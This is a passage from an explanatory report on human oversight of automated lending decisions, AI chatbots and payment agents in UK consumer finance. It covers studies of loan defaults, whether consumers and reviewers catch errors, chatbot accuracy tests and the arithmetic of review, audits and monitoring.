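Khoei applied this method to about 180,000 new-car loans made from 2018 to 2022. She found no significant difference between automated and human decisions before COVID-19. After the pandemic began, automated loans became more likely to default relative to loans that analysts had approved, by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months.

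The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Only 2.7% of all the loans in this sample defaulted within 36 months, so an increase of 14.3 percentage points is very large. It is possible because it applies only to the small share of loans that switched to software at a threshold. But the estimate is calculated by dividing by that small share, which also magnifies errors. After adjustments, crossing a threshold made automation only about 8.5 points more likely, so a 0.1-point difference in defaults from some other cause would look like an effect of more than 1 point.

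Khoei also compared lenders that used only software with lenders that used both software and analysts. The share of loans defaulting within 12 months rose by 1.2 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders, and the share defaulting within 36 months rose by 2.6 points more. These increases are more plausible but still large, since 4.7% of loans across all the lenders defaulted within 36 months. The rise was greatest among borrowers with low credit scores. This comparison is harder to interpret, however, because fully automated lenders may differ in other ways that mattered during the pandemic.

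Khoei's explanation is that the analysts knew government support had temporarily inflated credit scores and some industries were about to lay off workers. The models could not account for this until enough new borrowers had repaid or defaulted. After the pandemic began, analysts approved smaller and shorter loans than the models did. The gap in defaults later narrowed, which is consistent with lenders having updated their models with new data.

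But Khoei has no records of the analysts' reasoning and infers it from the loan terms. Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on analyst-approved loans, which she acknowledges may explain some of the extra defaults. If so, borrowers defaulted partly because lenders charged them more to make up for the software's weakness.

The result is good news for consumers about one kind of error, lending too much. A borrower is usually better off with a smaller loan she can repay than with a larger one that ends in repossession of her car. But the records cover only loans that lenders made. If the analysts refused more people out of caution, some of those people would have repaid, and the default rates would not show it.

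Lenders that still had analysts could not expand human review quickly. Khoei found that they moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people, which she attributes to limited staff and the time needed to train more. Fully automated lenders had no analysts to turn to.

Online lenders to small businesses faced a similar problem. The Review of Finance paper *Models behaving badly* explains that these lenders relied strictly on hard data, such as credit scores and bank statements, and that their models were at risk of failing when COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. According to Khoei, the research found that the lenders kept their terms essentially unchanged but sharply reduced or stopped lending. Their managers had evidently noticed that the models were no longer reliable. But cutting off lending is a crude correction, because sound businesses lose credit along with those that would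 have defaulted.

### Car loans in ordinary times

The evidence favours software when conditions are stable. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) described a randomised experiment in American car lending that compared loans underwritten by an algorithm with those underwritten by people. They thought people might do better with applicants who had low incomes and little credit history, because an experienced underwriter can use soft information, meaning details that are hard to quantify.

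*Rise of the Machines* reports that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, human performance largely declined while the algorithm's stayed relatively stable.

The gap was also wider at thresholds where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an underwriter who wants to stay on good terms with a dealer may approve a doubtful loan.

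Other studies that Khoei cites reached similar conclusions. Fuster and colleagues found in 2019 that automated lenders processed applications faster without increasing the risk of default. Howell and colleagues found that automation reduced discrimination in credit decisions. Gao, Yi and Zhang found that automation gave more high-risk borrowers access to credit without raising their default rates, which suggests that human underwriters had been refusing people who would have repaid.

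Khoei's findings are compatible with those of Jansen and colleagues. Both found little difference between people and software before the pandemic for borrowers with fairly good credit scores. They seem to disagree about riskier borrowers, but they studied them under different conditions. In ordinary times, a model can benefit from training on more risky loans than any underwriter has seen. When a pandemic changes who is likely to lose their job, that training becomes less useful, and an underwriter who follows the news may have an advantage.

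This does not mean that people should decide every loan in case conditions change. Suppose software prevents one default per 100 loans in an ordinary year but causes three extra defaults per 100 in a year of crisis. If a crisis occurs in a share *q* of years, having people decide every loan reduces defaults only if

3*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > ¼

A crisis would have to come more than once every four years for a lender to do better by always using people. A lender does better if it uses software in ordinary years and can move loans to people when conditions change, as long as somebody notices the change in time.

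### Which errors people catch

The evidence differs by type of error, and for some types there is very little.

| Type of error | Do people catch it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains a wrong fact, or leaves out a relevant one, and the reviewer can check | They can, but nobody in these studies measured how often they do | Khoei's account of how analysts work |
| Conditions have changed since the model's training | Probably, at least for loans that borrowers can't afford | Khoei's default rates |
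| The recorded facts are correct but misleading | Mostly not, if the reviewer has only those facts | Sele and Chugunova |
| The model favours one group over another | Not reliably, and reviewers may add biases of their own | Gaudeul and colleagues |

None of these experiments or lending studies involved a chatbot's answers or an AI agent's actions. American Banker discusses agents, but through the opinions of consultants and bankers. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, said that AI output had become so good that he could see where people were failing to verify it properly. Duffus said that agents work much faster than earlier systems and that it is much harder to notice when an employee isn't paying attention. Neither gave a figure for how many errors people miss.

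Reviewers might catch some chatbot errors more reliably than errors in credit scores. If a chatbot gives the wrong annual ISA limit, a reviewer can look up the right one, but she has no way to look up whether a loan applicant will default next year. Advice about a pension transfer is harder to check than an ISA limit, because the reviewer needs to know whether the chatbot asked the right questions as well as whether its statements were true.

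A reviewer can spot an AI agent's payment to the wrong company by comparing it with the invoice, but would have to repeat the agent's search to learn that it passed over a better savings account.

A loan officer can hold an application while checking it, but a chatbot's answer normally reaches the customer before any employee has seen it.

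## Consumers as checkers of AI decisions and advice

When no employee reviews an AI system's output, the consumer is the last person who can catch a mistake in it. She has to notice the mistake, know that she can complain, and get somebody to correct it or compensate her. Many people do not complete all of these steps. If half of those harmed by an error notice it, half of those who notice complain, and 60% of the complaints succeed, only 15% of those harmed get a correction or compensation.

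### Spotting a wrong credit decision

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested which explanations help people spot a wrong credit decision. The researchers, from the FCA and the University of Warwick, recruited 8,860 UK adults for an online experiment. For each of five credit card applications, participants saw the applicant's details and a message from the lender giving its decision. They imagined being the applicant, assumed the details were true, and either accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and paid them for correct answers.

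Two of the decisions, an acceptance and a refusal, were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals. One came from an error in the data, a debt collection account the applicant had never had. The other two came from errors in the decision logic, meaning that the algorithm used correct data badly. It refused an applicant earning £180,000 solely because of one debt collection account. It also refused an applicant who had made a late payment and was using most of her credit limit, without considering her income of £280,000.

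The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation:

- The data list gave all six facts available to the algorithm, the source of each and the average for past applicants. It did not show which facts had mattered.
- The factor list gave only the facts the algorithm had considered, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- The combined list added sources and averages to the factor list.
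- The combined list with a rule also gave the exact rule, such as refusing anyone with a debt collection account in the past 24 months.

In every group, more than 90% of participants judged each correct decision correctly. The table shows how many judged the wrongful refusals correctly, and the average over all five decisions. Some figures may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| | Data list | Factor list | Combined list | Combined list with rule |
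|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Income ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

Most people found the wrong input whichever explanation they had, but the data list made it slightly harder to spot, by about 2 percentage points. This was probably because the list gave people more to check. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the lender's messages, in which the false debt account was one of six rows in the data list but the only row in each of the other three explanations. Belton and colleagues suggest that errors stand out more when fewer figures surround them.

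When the error is in the logic, every figure in the message is correct, so the applicant has to ask whether the refusal makes sense. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see how an algorithm reached its decision check whether it followed its own logic, not whether that logic was sound. For example, a participant who reads that the lender refuses anyone with a debt collection account, and sees that the applicant has one, can confirm that the rule was followed and stop there.

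The wording of the messages may also explain the result. The data list put the £180,000 income beside an average of £43,166, while the other explanations left income out, although it still appeared in the applicant's details. Only the data list came with a warning that the algorithm did not always consider everything shown. Participants who saw the data list therefore had better clues that the algorithm had missed something. But these clues can't explain why adding the rule to the combined list cut accuracy from 71% to 59%, since the messages with and without the rule were otherwise the same. That drop is the best evidence for the researchers' explanation, though they say they did not design the experiment to find out why explanations work.

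Participants did not realise which explanation served them best. Those given the data list did better on average than the other groups, but fewer of them felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (72%, compared with 76% to 78%), and fewer thought they had enough information. A lender that asked customers which explanation they preferred might therefore choose one that left more errors unchallenged.

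Many participants also missed the lender's statement about human oversight. Every message explained that the algorithm did not decide alone but helped credit card officers find riskier applications. In a later question, only 46% of those who saw the data list, and about 34% of those who also saw the rule, correctly chose the description in which the algorithm flags risky applicants for manual review.

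The experiment is a better guide to data errors than to errors in logic. The researchers called a refusal wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment, so a participant could reasonably accept the refusal of the £280,000 earner who was using 80% of her credit limit. Wrongful refusals were also far more common in the experiment than they should be at a real lender. If 10 of a lender's 1,000 refusals rested on wrong data, and its applicants behaved like the participants with the data list, they would challenge about 9 of those 10 and about 59 of the 990 correct refusals. The mistaken challenges would be tolerable because they only make the lender look again, while a loan officer's mistaken override changes the decision. But participants only had to click a button, whereas a real applicant has to make her case.

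A credit applicant would probably spot a stranger's missed payment wrongly attributed to her if the bank's message listed it, but British lenders do not have to list it. Even a full list would not show her that the model overstates the risk of everyone who has recently moved to the country.

### Spotting a wrong answer from a chatbot

A credit applicant knows whether she missed a payment, but people who ask a chatbot about capital gains tax usually don't know the answer. They need either a reliable chatbot or a way to check its answers.

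In 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five AI tools. Which?'s *Can AI replace financial advice?* explains that the questions were among those people most often search for online. Experts marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy and four other qualities. Google's Gemini scored highest for accuracy at 67%, followed by Microsoft's Copilot at 66% and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, at 61%. ChatGPT and Perplexity each scored 58%.

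These percentages are average marks, so they don't mean that a third of Gemini's answers were wrong. A tool could score 67% by making small mistakes in every answer, or by answering two-thirds of the questions perfectly and the rest uselessly, and the risks to a consumer would be very different. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with web search on gave different results. Both objections have some merit, and providers update their models often, but consumers did get these answers to ordinary questions from free tools.

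Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes an earlier Which? test covering money, law, health and consumer rights. Researchers put 40 questions to six tools in September 2025, and experts reviewed 228 answers. One question contained a deliberate mistake, asking how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance" when the limit was £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. ChatGPT and Copilot missed it and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. A consumer who believes the limit is £25,000 has no reason to doubt an answer based on that figure.

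Rankings offer little help in choosing a tool. Perplexity came first overall in Which?'s 2025 test but joint last with ChatGPT in the 2026 test, though the later test covered only money. Greenberg, in *Brits Turn to AI Chatbots for Financial Advice*, reports that ChatGPT came first in psyfi money's study of cryptocurrency advice, scoring 82 out of 100. The score counted jargon and ease of reading as well as accuracy. Grok came last with 16, though its cryptocurrency prices were the closest to the market, off by an average of 0.48%, compared with 765% for Gemini's.

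In the same study, when psyfi money asked for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency in 2026, Claude described the exchange Binance as registered with the FCA, but Greenberg reports that Binance had been under orders since 2021 to stop regulated activities in the UK. TechRadar's *The AI advice gap*, an opinion piece by the founder of a brokerage, reports this error but attributes it only to "an investigation". The example is one answer from one model, so it shows that such an error can happen but not how often. The study's publisher is also not entirely disinterested, since Raconteur describes psyfi money as a financial comparison and research site.

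TechRadar's article also claims that Sky News gave three chatbots "£16,000 in real savings", but according to Fast Data Science's *AI for financial advice*, the chatbots only answered a question and managed no money. Sky's money team asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini what to do with £16,000, its figure for the average person's savings, to get the best long-term return. An adviser at Hargreaves Lansdown, an investment company, found the recommendations too concentrated in areas such as American technology shares, and often unsuited to UK tax rules. The criticism agrees with Which?'s finding that answers about investing leaned towards the United States, but a single question can't give an error rate, and the adviser's employer competes for the same savers.

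Some of these errors are easy to catch. A user can look up whether Binance is authorised in the FCA's Firm Checker. In Which?'s 2026 test, ChatGPT invented a savings product, which a saver would discover when she tried to open an account. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and the current rates are on the government's website. But people have to make these checks. In an October 2026 FCA survey, only 38% of under-35s said they would check whether a firm was authorised before investing, compared with 73% of over-65s.

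Consumers notice other errors only when it is too late to correct them. When Which? asked ChatGPT and Gemini about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, both said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who followed the chatbots' advice might leave out an illness from last year and learn of the mistake only when the insurer refused to cover her hospital bill.

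The hardest mistake for consumers to notice is a chatbot's failure to ask a question it should have asked. In TechRadar's *I asked AI for financial advice on everyday money decisions*, a journalist told ChatGPT she was 38 and had £20,000 in savings. It suggested how much to keep in cash and how much to invest before finding out whether she owned a home, had dependants or planned a large purchase. Even if she checked every sentence of such an answer against a good source and found no errors, the split could still be wrong for her. Chatbots do sometimes ask for relevant details first. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about salary and deposit before answering.

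### Knowing whether one can complain

Rusu said in her October 2026 speech that four in five less experienced investors under 40 had used AI to help with investing, and that only 40% of people knew they had no recourse if its advice went wrong.

The first figure comes from the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, which reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Four in five had used AI for this purpose, and about two-thirds did so occasionally or regularly. Because the survey covered only people interested in investing, the figure doesn't describe young adults in general.

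COVER reports the speech's second figure as 40% of those using AI for advice, but The Paypers reports it as 40% of consumers. The Paypers' version matches the figure for all respondents in the survey for the Mills Review, so the 40% probably describes the public. Most of the other 60% said they didn't know, so the figure doesn't mean that they expect compensation.

Although 73% of the young investors knew that AI could be inaccurate, many misunderstood who would cover losses from its mistakes. In the same group, 32% wrongly expected compensation from the Financial Ombudsman Service or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, and 44% thought that financial information from AI was regulated.

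This knowledge helps customers of a regulated firm after something has gone wrong, because those who don't know they can complain won't get their money back. It helps users of a general-purpose chatbot only beforehand, when a saver who knows that any loss will be hers may check the answer, invest less or ask someone accountable. This is the best argument for the clearer disclaimers the FCA wants, but neither survey tested whether a disclaimer changes what people do. Some may read it and carry on, since 38% of the young investors already thought it was fine to invest solely on AI's output.

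### The same wrong answer from two chatbots

A woman has £15,000 for a house deposit and is considering her bank's one-year savings account, which pays 4%. She asks the bank's chatbot whether she can withdraw the money early without a charge, and it tells her she can. In fact, the bank charges 180 days' interest. When she withdraws the money to buy a flat, she loses about £296 (15,000 × 0.04 × 180/365).

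She complains to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to give her a final answer. It knows who she is and should have a record of the conversation. If it rejects her complaint, she has six months to take the case to the ombudsman, which costs her nothing. She might not recover the full amount. The bank could point out that the charge was in the terms she accepted, and the ombudsman would consider what she would have done if the chatbot had answered correctly. If she would have chosen an easy-access account paying 3.5%, her loss is a little less than £296, because she earned more interest before she withdrew than that account would have paid.

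The bank might have labelled its chatbot's answers as information rather than advice. Fortune's *AI may finally be ready to manage your money* (2026) describes a similar disclaimer on Freya, a chatbot run by the American investment company Fidelity. In Britain, such a label shouldn't defeat the woman's complaint, because the bank gave her false information about its own account. But it might discourage her from complaining if she thinks it means nobody is responsible.

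A customer who gets negligent advice from a bank that is still in business can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays when an authorised firm has failed and cannot meet claims against it. TechRadar's opinion piece confuses these two protections when it says that a customer who gets negligent advice from a bank can claim from the scheme.

Suppose instead that she asked a general-purpose chatbot and got the same answer. If she complains to the bank, it can reply that it applied its published terms and told her nothing false. Financial regulation doesn't cover the chatbot's provider, so neither the ombudsman nor the compensation scheme can help her. She can report the answer to the provider, which may improve the chatbot but won't repay her. She could sue under consumer law, but would have to spend many hours on an uncertain claim for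 £296.

Proving what happened would also be harder. When Which? sent its findings to OpenAI, the company replied that its own tests had produced different results. A provider could give a customer the same reply about an answer she received months ago from a free version it has since replaced, so she would need to have saved the conversation.

Her complaint could also help other customers, because FCA rules require a bank to look for the causes of recurring complaints, and the bank might then correct the chatbot. But the bank has to act, and Hello Digit carried on despite daily complaints about overdrafts. A bank can also avoid relying on checks by the customers least able to make them. According to The Paypers, the FCA's examples of good practice include a firm that kept a live list of signs of vulnerability. Its chatbot used the list to flag people who might need a human adviser.

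### Consent given to an agent

A customer who asks a chatbot a question can at least read the answer before acting on it. If she uses an AI agent that acts by itself, she agrees to a type of action in advance and learns about each action afterwards, if at all. In the Mills survey, one in five people said they would probably use such a service, which is equivalent to 11 million UK adults according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*.

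Suppose a customer lets an agent pay household bills of up to £200 each to companies she has named. She can then check the log for payments that break these limits, such as one for £260 or one to a company she hasn't named. If her bank knows the limits, it can block these payments.

The limits don't help her with mistakes the agent makes within them. If the agent pays a £45 broadband bill twice, the log will show two permitted payments to a permitted company. If it renews her home insurance for £190 when the same cover was available for £140, the log will show a correct payment but not the cheaper policy. She is in much the same position as the participants who saw the lender's rule, because she can confirm that the agent stayed within its limits without asking whether it did well.

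Reading the log may not be worth her time either. If the agent takes 60 actions a month and gets 1 in 100 wrong, she would have to read about 100 entries to find one mistake, which would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. If the average mistake costs £4, checking saves her less than £5 an hour. She could ask for alerts only on payments above £100, but then she wouldn't hear about the second broadband payment.

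Her consent also affects what she can get back. UK payment rules generally require a bank to refund payments the customer did not authorise. She has a good case for a refund of the £260, because it went beyond what she had agreed to. She probably did authorise the second £45, so she would have to ask the broadband company to return it. She may have no claim to the £50 she overpaid for insurance. If she had set the limit at £500 to avoid interruptions, the £260 payment to a named company would probably have counted as authorised, and she could have lost her right to a refund as well as a chance to notice the mistake.

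The FCA has started asking firms to prepare for such disputes. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* describes guidance from November 2026, in which the FCA expects a firm to work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The firm should also consider whether to accept an agent's payments at all, and what liability it would take on. A bank that can't see the customer's limits can't stop the £260 payment, and may struggle to establish later whether she authorised it. If she gave the agent her password, the bank's records may show that she made the payment herself.

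## What effective oversight requires

Customers miss many of the errors that harm them, so a firm that promises human oversight needs effective checks of its own. A human check is effective if it removes more harm than it adds.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. He corrects 60% of the wrong decisions (120) and wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct ones (98). The lender ends up with 178 wrong decisions, 22 fewer than the model made alone. If he instead overturns 1.5% of the correct decisions (147), the lender ends up with 227 wrong decisions, 27 more than the model made alone.

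Both results follow from the rule given earlier, that review reduces errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *w* his wrong-override rate. The left side is the share of all decisions that he puts right, and the right side is the share that he spoils. In the example, the left side is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, so *w* has to stay below 0.012/0.98, or about 1.2%. A reviewer who catches most of the model's errors still makes matters worse if he overturns more than about one correct decision in 82.

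Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. At the lower rate of wrong overrides, 120 of the reviewer's 218 overrides (55%) are right, compared with 120 of 267 (45%) at the higher rate. A lender can check this without knowing how often its model errs, because it only has to examine the overrides.

Some errors also harm customers more than others. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a customer £200, because she borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, and an unaffordable loan costs her £1,000. Of the model's 200 errors, 150 are wrongful refusals and 50 are unaffordable loans, and the reviewer corrects 60% of each. The remaining harm then depends on whether the correct decisions he overturns are approvals or refusals.

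| What the reviewer does | Wrong decisions | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no review) | 200 | £80,000 |
| Wrongly refuses 98 good applicants | 178 | £51,600 |
| Wrongly approves 98 unaffordable loans | 178 | £130,000 |
| Wrongly refuses 147 good applicants | 227 | £61,400 |

Approving 98 unaffordable loans leaves customers worse off than no review would, although the number of errors falls. Refusing 147 good applicants leaves them better off, although the number rises. To allow for this, let *H*₁ be the average harm of the errors the reviewer corrects (£400 here) and *H*₂ the average harm of those he adds. Review reduces harm only if

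*e* × *c* × *H*₁ > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *H*₂

Review also costs money. Reviewing 10,000 decisions at five minutes each takes 833 hours, which costs £25,000 at £30 an hour. The best result in the table saves £28,400, but that money goes to customers, so a lender that counts only its own money may decide not to pay for review. The consultancy BCG advises firms to include review time in the business case before they build a system, because managers who later have to meet efficiency targets will press staff to hurry.

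### Reviewing every case

Mills writes that human oversight "is not a simple safeguard". Reviewers can add judgement and accountability, but oversight weakens if they have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. For Mills, a firm must therefore do more than say that a person remains in the loop. It must specify what reviewers should do, what they see, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and what happens to it afterwards.

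A person who reviews every case can find errors that show up in a single file, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else, but can't see that a model overstates the risk of a whole group. Because most decisions are correct, reviewing all of them also gives the reviewer the most opportunities to change a correct decision to a wrong one.

A reviewer needs the documents behind the model's inputs and a way to contact the applicant. In experiments by Sele and Chugunova and by the Joint Research Centre, people mostly had the same facts as the model and did not improve on it.

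BCG recommends that the system also show the reviewer the evidence against its own output. In BCG's example, a system reports that a permit application is complete because the form and both supporting documents are on file, but it doesn't mention that one of the documents may be unfinished. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's output whether or not it was right. A summary of only the favourable evidence could therefore reduce the share of errors the reviewer catches.

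BCG also suggests a written checklist, reviewers with relevant experience (a claims adjuster for repair estimates, for example) and a simple button for reporting errors. These suggestions are sensible, but BCG offers no data on how much any of them helps.

### Reviewing only uncertain cases

A lender can make human review more effective by sending people only the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the lender flags 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 100 of the 200 errors. The error rate among them is 10%, so review reduces the total number of errors as long as the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about 6.7% of the correct decisions. The reviewer whose wrong-override rate was 1.5% corrects 60 errors and adds about 14, a net reduction of about 46. When he checked all 10,000 decisions, he added a net 27 errors.

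The other 100 errors reach customers unchecked. If a customer's file includes somebody else's missed payment, the model cannot detect the mistake and can produce a clear-cut refusal that no reviewer sees.

The benefit also depends on how the lender measures uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which for a probability of default *p* is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the model treats the outcome as certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. Sending reviewers the cases with the highest entropy works for their hypothetical lender, which refuses anyone more likely than not to default, because entropy peaks at that lender's cut-off. But for a lender with a cut-off of 10%, an applicant with a 9.9% chance of default has an entropy of only 0.47, while one at 50% has the maximum. Its reviewers would mostly see people it was clearly going to refuse.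 That lender would do better to pick cases near its own cut-off, as the porter's bank does with its band from 4% to 8%.

A reviewer also needs to know why a case is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues distinguish randomness in the outcome from gaps in what the model has learned. If 7% of thousands of similar borrowers defaulted, a loan officer can do little to predict more precisely whether this one will. If the model was trained on only a dozen similar borrowers, the true risk might be 3% or 15%, and a phone call to the applicant could help the officer estimate it.

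### How a warning flag can discriminate

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling uncertain cases. In selective abstention, the system hides its prediction and the reviewer decides unaided. In selective friction, the system shows its prediction with a yellow flag marking it as uncertain. Both can discriminate against minority groups, because lenders often have fewer or less complete records on these groups, which makes predictions about their members more uncertain.

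Suppose a model would accept 1,000 minority applicants and 1,000 majority applicants, but flags 200 of the minority applicants and 80 of the majority applicants. If a loan officer cautiously refuses one in ten flagged applicants, he turns away 20 from the minority and 8 from the majority. He does this even though he treats all flagged applicants alike and ethnicity plays no part in the flagging or in his decisions. Sargeant and colleagues consider such refusals the most troubling outcome, because these applicants would have got the loan without the officer's intervention.

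Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination. This happens when a neutral-looking rule puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage, and the firm can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that selective friction is easier to defend than abstention. Under abstention, people in the affected group more often get a slower, less consistent decision, and the reviewer loses whatever information the prediction contained. A flag keeps everyone in the same process, but it could still be unlawful if a lender's own records showed that it led to biased refusals.

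Adding a human reviewer can exempt a lender from the safeguards on solely automated decisions, but it may also make the lender liable under the Equality Act for what the reviewer does.

Nobody has shown that yellow flags improve lending decisions, and Sargeant and colleagues call their effect uncertain. They cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged. That study examined bail judges, so it is only indirect evidence about loan officers. It also found that a minority of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which suggests that a lender should measure each reviewer's performance.

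Warnings can also lose their effect. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores, it required five written warnings with each report. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and the score they have just read influences them anyway. A reviewer who sees flags on half of his files will probably soon ignore the flags.

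To guard against rubber-stamping, Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging how uncertain each prediction was, whether the system raised a flag, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. Most firms that ask for reasons would naturally ask only about disagreements, which makes agreeing easier. Requiring a reason either way removes that difference in effort, though researchers have not yet established which kinds of record improve decisions.

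### Random audits

A random audit can find the errors that selective review misses, because every decision has a chance of being in the sample. The auditor should see the full file, check the facts with the applicant, and make her own judgement before she learns what the model and the reviewer decided. Otherwise she may defer to them just as the reviewer deferred to the model.

Audits can estimate a lender's error rate because a random sample has, on average, the same error rate as the whole, which is not true of complaints. But small samples give only rough estimates. If 2% of a lender's refusals are wrong, an audit of 300 refusals should find about 6 errors, but could easily find anything from 2 to 11. An audit of that size would reveal an error rate of 10%, but it couldn't distinguish 2% from 3%.

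A lender can learn more about whether its reviewer helps, for the same effort, by auditing his overrides separately. The original example has only 218 overrides, so the lender can check them all and see whether more than half were right. It can then sample the other 9,782 decisions to find errors he missed. About 0.8% of those are wrong, so an audit of 500 should find around four.

Audits are better at finding wrong facts than wrong predictions. An auditor can establish that a debt recorded against an applicant belonged to someone else, but not that a refused applicant would have repaid. To learn that, the lender would have to lend to a random few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accept that some of them would default and be harmed as a result.

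### Planted errors

Real errors are rare, and a lender usually doesn't know where they are, so it can't easily tell how many a reviewer catches. BCG suggests that the lender occasionally plant an error in the reviewer's work. If the reviewer accepts it, the system notifies them that they missed a test. BCG says, without giving figures, that these reminders are often sufficient to keep people checking carefully, but that too many planted errors waste time and too few have little effect.

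Planted errors provide a direct but imprecise measure of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 over three months, the true rate is probably between about 45% and 75%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who catches very few.

A firm that scores reviewers only on planted errors will teach them to override too often, since a reviewer who overrides every decision gets a perfect score. It should also plant files that look odd but are correct, such as one for an applicant whose income doubled because she changed jobs, to measure how often reviewers overturn good decisions. Finally, it has to intercept the test cases after review so that no real customer receives a planted refusal.

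Planting errors in files tests reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A reviewer may spot every mismatched address and still miss that the model penalises certain postcodes, because each affected file looks normal on its own.

BCG also recommends an easier check, comparing how often reviewers reject outputs with how often the system erred in testing. If tests suggest that 20% of outputs are wrong and reviewers reject only 5%, they are probably not checking properly, or the system is behaving differently in use. But matching rates don't prove that reviewers are catching the errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer rejects 200 at random. The rates match, but on average the reviewer would catch only 40 errors and reject 160 correct outputs.

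### Monitoring outcomes by customer group

Some errors are visible only in the results for many customers. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of borrowers who recently moved to the country will default, and the true rate is 3%. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the lender expects 50 defaults and sees about 30, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Among 100 borrowers, it expects 5 and sees about 3, a gap that chance could easily produce.

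The person doing this monitoring needs predicted and actual outcomes for each group, rather than individual files. Sargeant and colleagues point out that a model's estimates can be right for borrowers as a whole but wrong for particular groups. The same approach works outside lending. For example, a savings app like Hello Digit's could compare overdraft rates between customers with low balances and everyone else.

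Outcome monitoring also has limits. Defaults take months to appear, lenders can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a bank may not hold data on characteristics such as ethnicity. A lender can get an earlier warning from figures that change immediately, such as refusal rates or the share of decisions that customers successfully challenge. But a difference in refusal rates between groups is only a reason to investigate, since the groups may differ in income or debts.

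As with audits, the support for this kind of monitoring is statistical. Mills adds that firms can no longer rely on testing a model once before release, because customers' behaviour and fraud patterns change and suppliers update their models. Firms also need to watch for deterioration while a system is in use. Firms using AI for customer support and fraud detection told him they were moving towards real-time monitoring.

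British law places a stronger duty on public bodies than on private lenders to check their software for bias. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was. According to Sargeant and colleagues, private lenders have no equivalent proactive duty under the Equality Act, though firms are expected to monitor their customers' outcomes under the Consumer Duty.

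### Power to halt the system

Stopping a system limits how many people an error reaches, but it doesn't find errors. If a faulty update wrongly refuses 50 applicants a day, a lender that notices and stops the system after two days has harmed 100 people, while one that waits for its monthly report has harmed about 1,500.

The person who can stop the system must see current figures beside normal ones, such as a refusal rate that jumped overnight from 20% to 35%, and must be able to act before being certain of a fault. Suppose a fault would cause 50 wrongful refusals a day, each costing the applicant £200, for a total of £10,000. Stopping the system would delay 1,000 applicants at a cost of £5 each, or £5,000, so it should be stopped if the chance of a fault is above 50%. If the overseer can hold back only the 350 refusals and let approvals continue, the cost falls to £1,750 and the threshold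 to 17.5%. A lender that can halt part of a system can therefore justify acting much sooner.

The evidence for halting is indirect. The online lenders that stopped lending during the pandemic also cut off sound businesses, and Khoei's findings on car loans suggest that it helps to have analysts who can take over.

### The FCA's two chatbot pilots

A bank can eventually count the defaults on its loans, but customers who get a bad answer from a chatbot may never report it. Testing before release therefore matters more for chatbots. *Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two pilots in which FCA staff tried out ways to do this testing.

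In one pilot, two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote simple definitions of financial terms such as "annuity", with examples. FCA experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon and the quality of the example. Software measured how easy the text was to read and how closely its meaning matched a definition written by a person.

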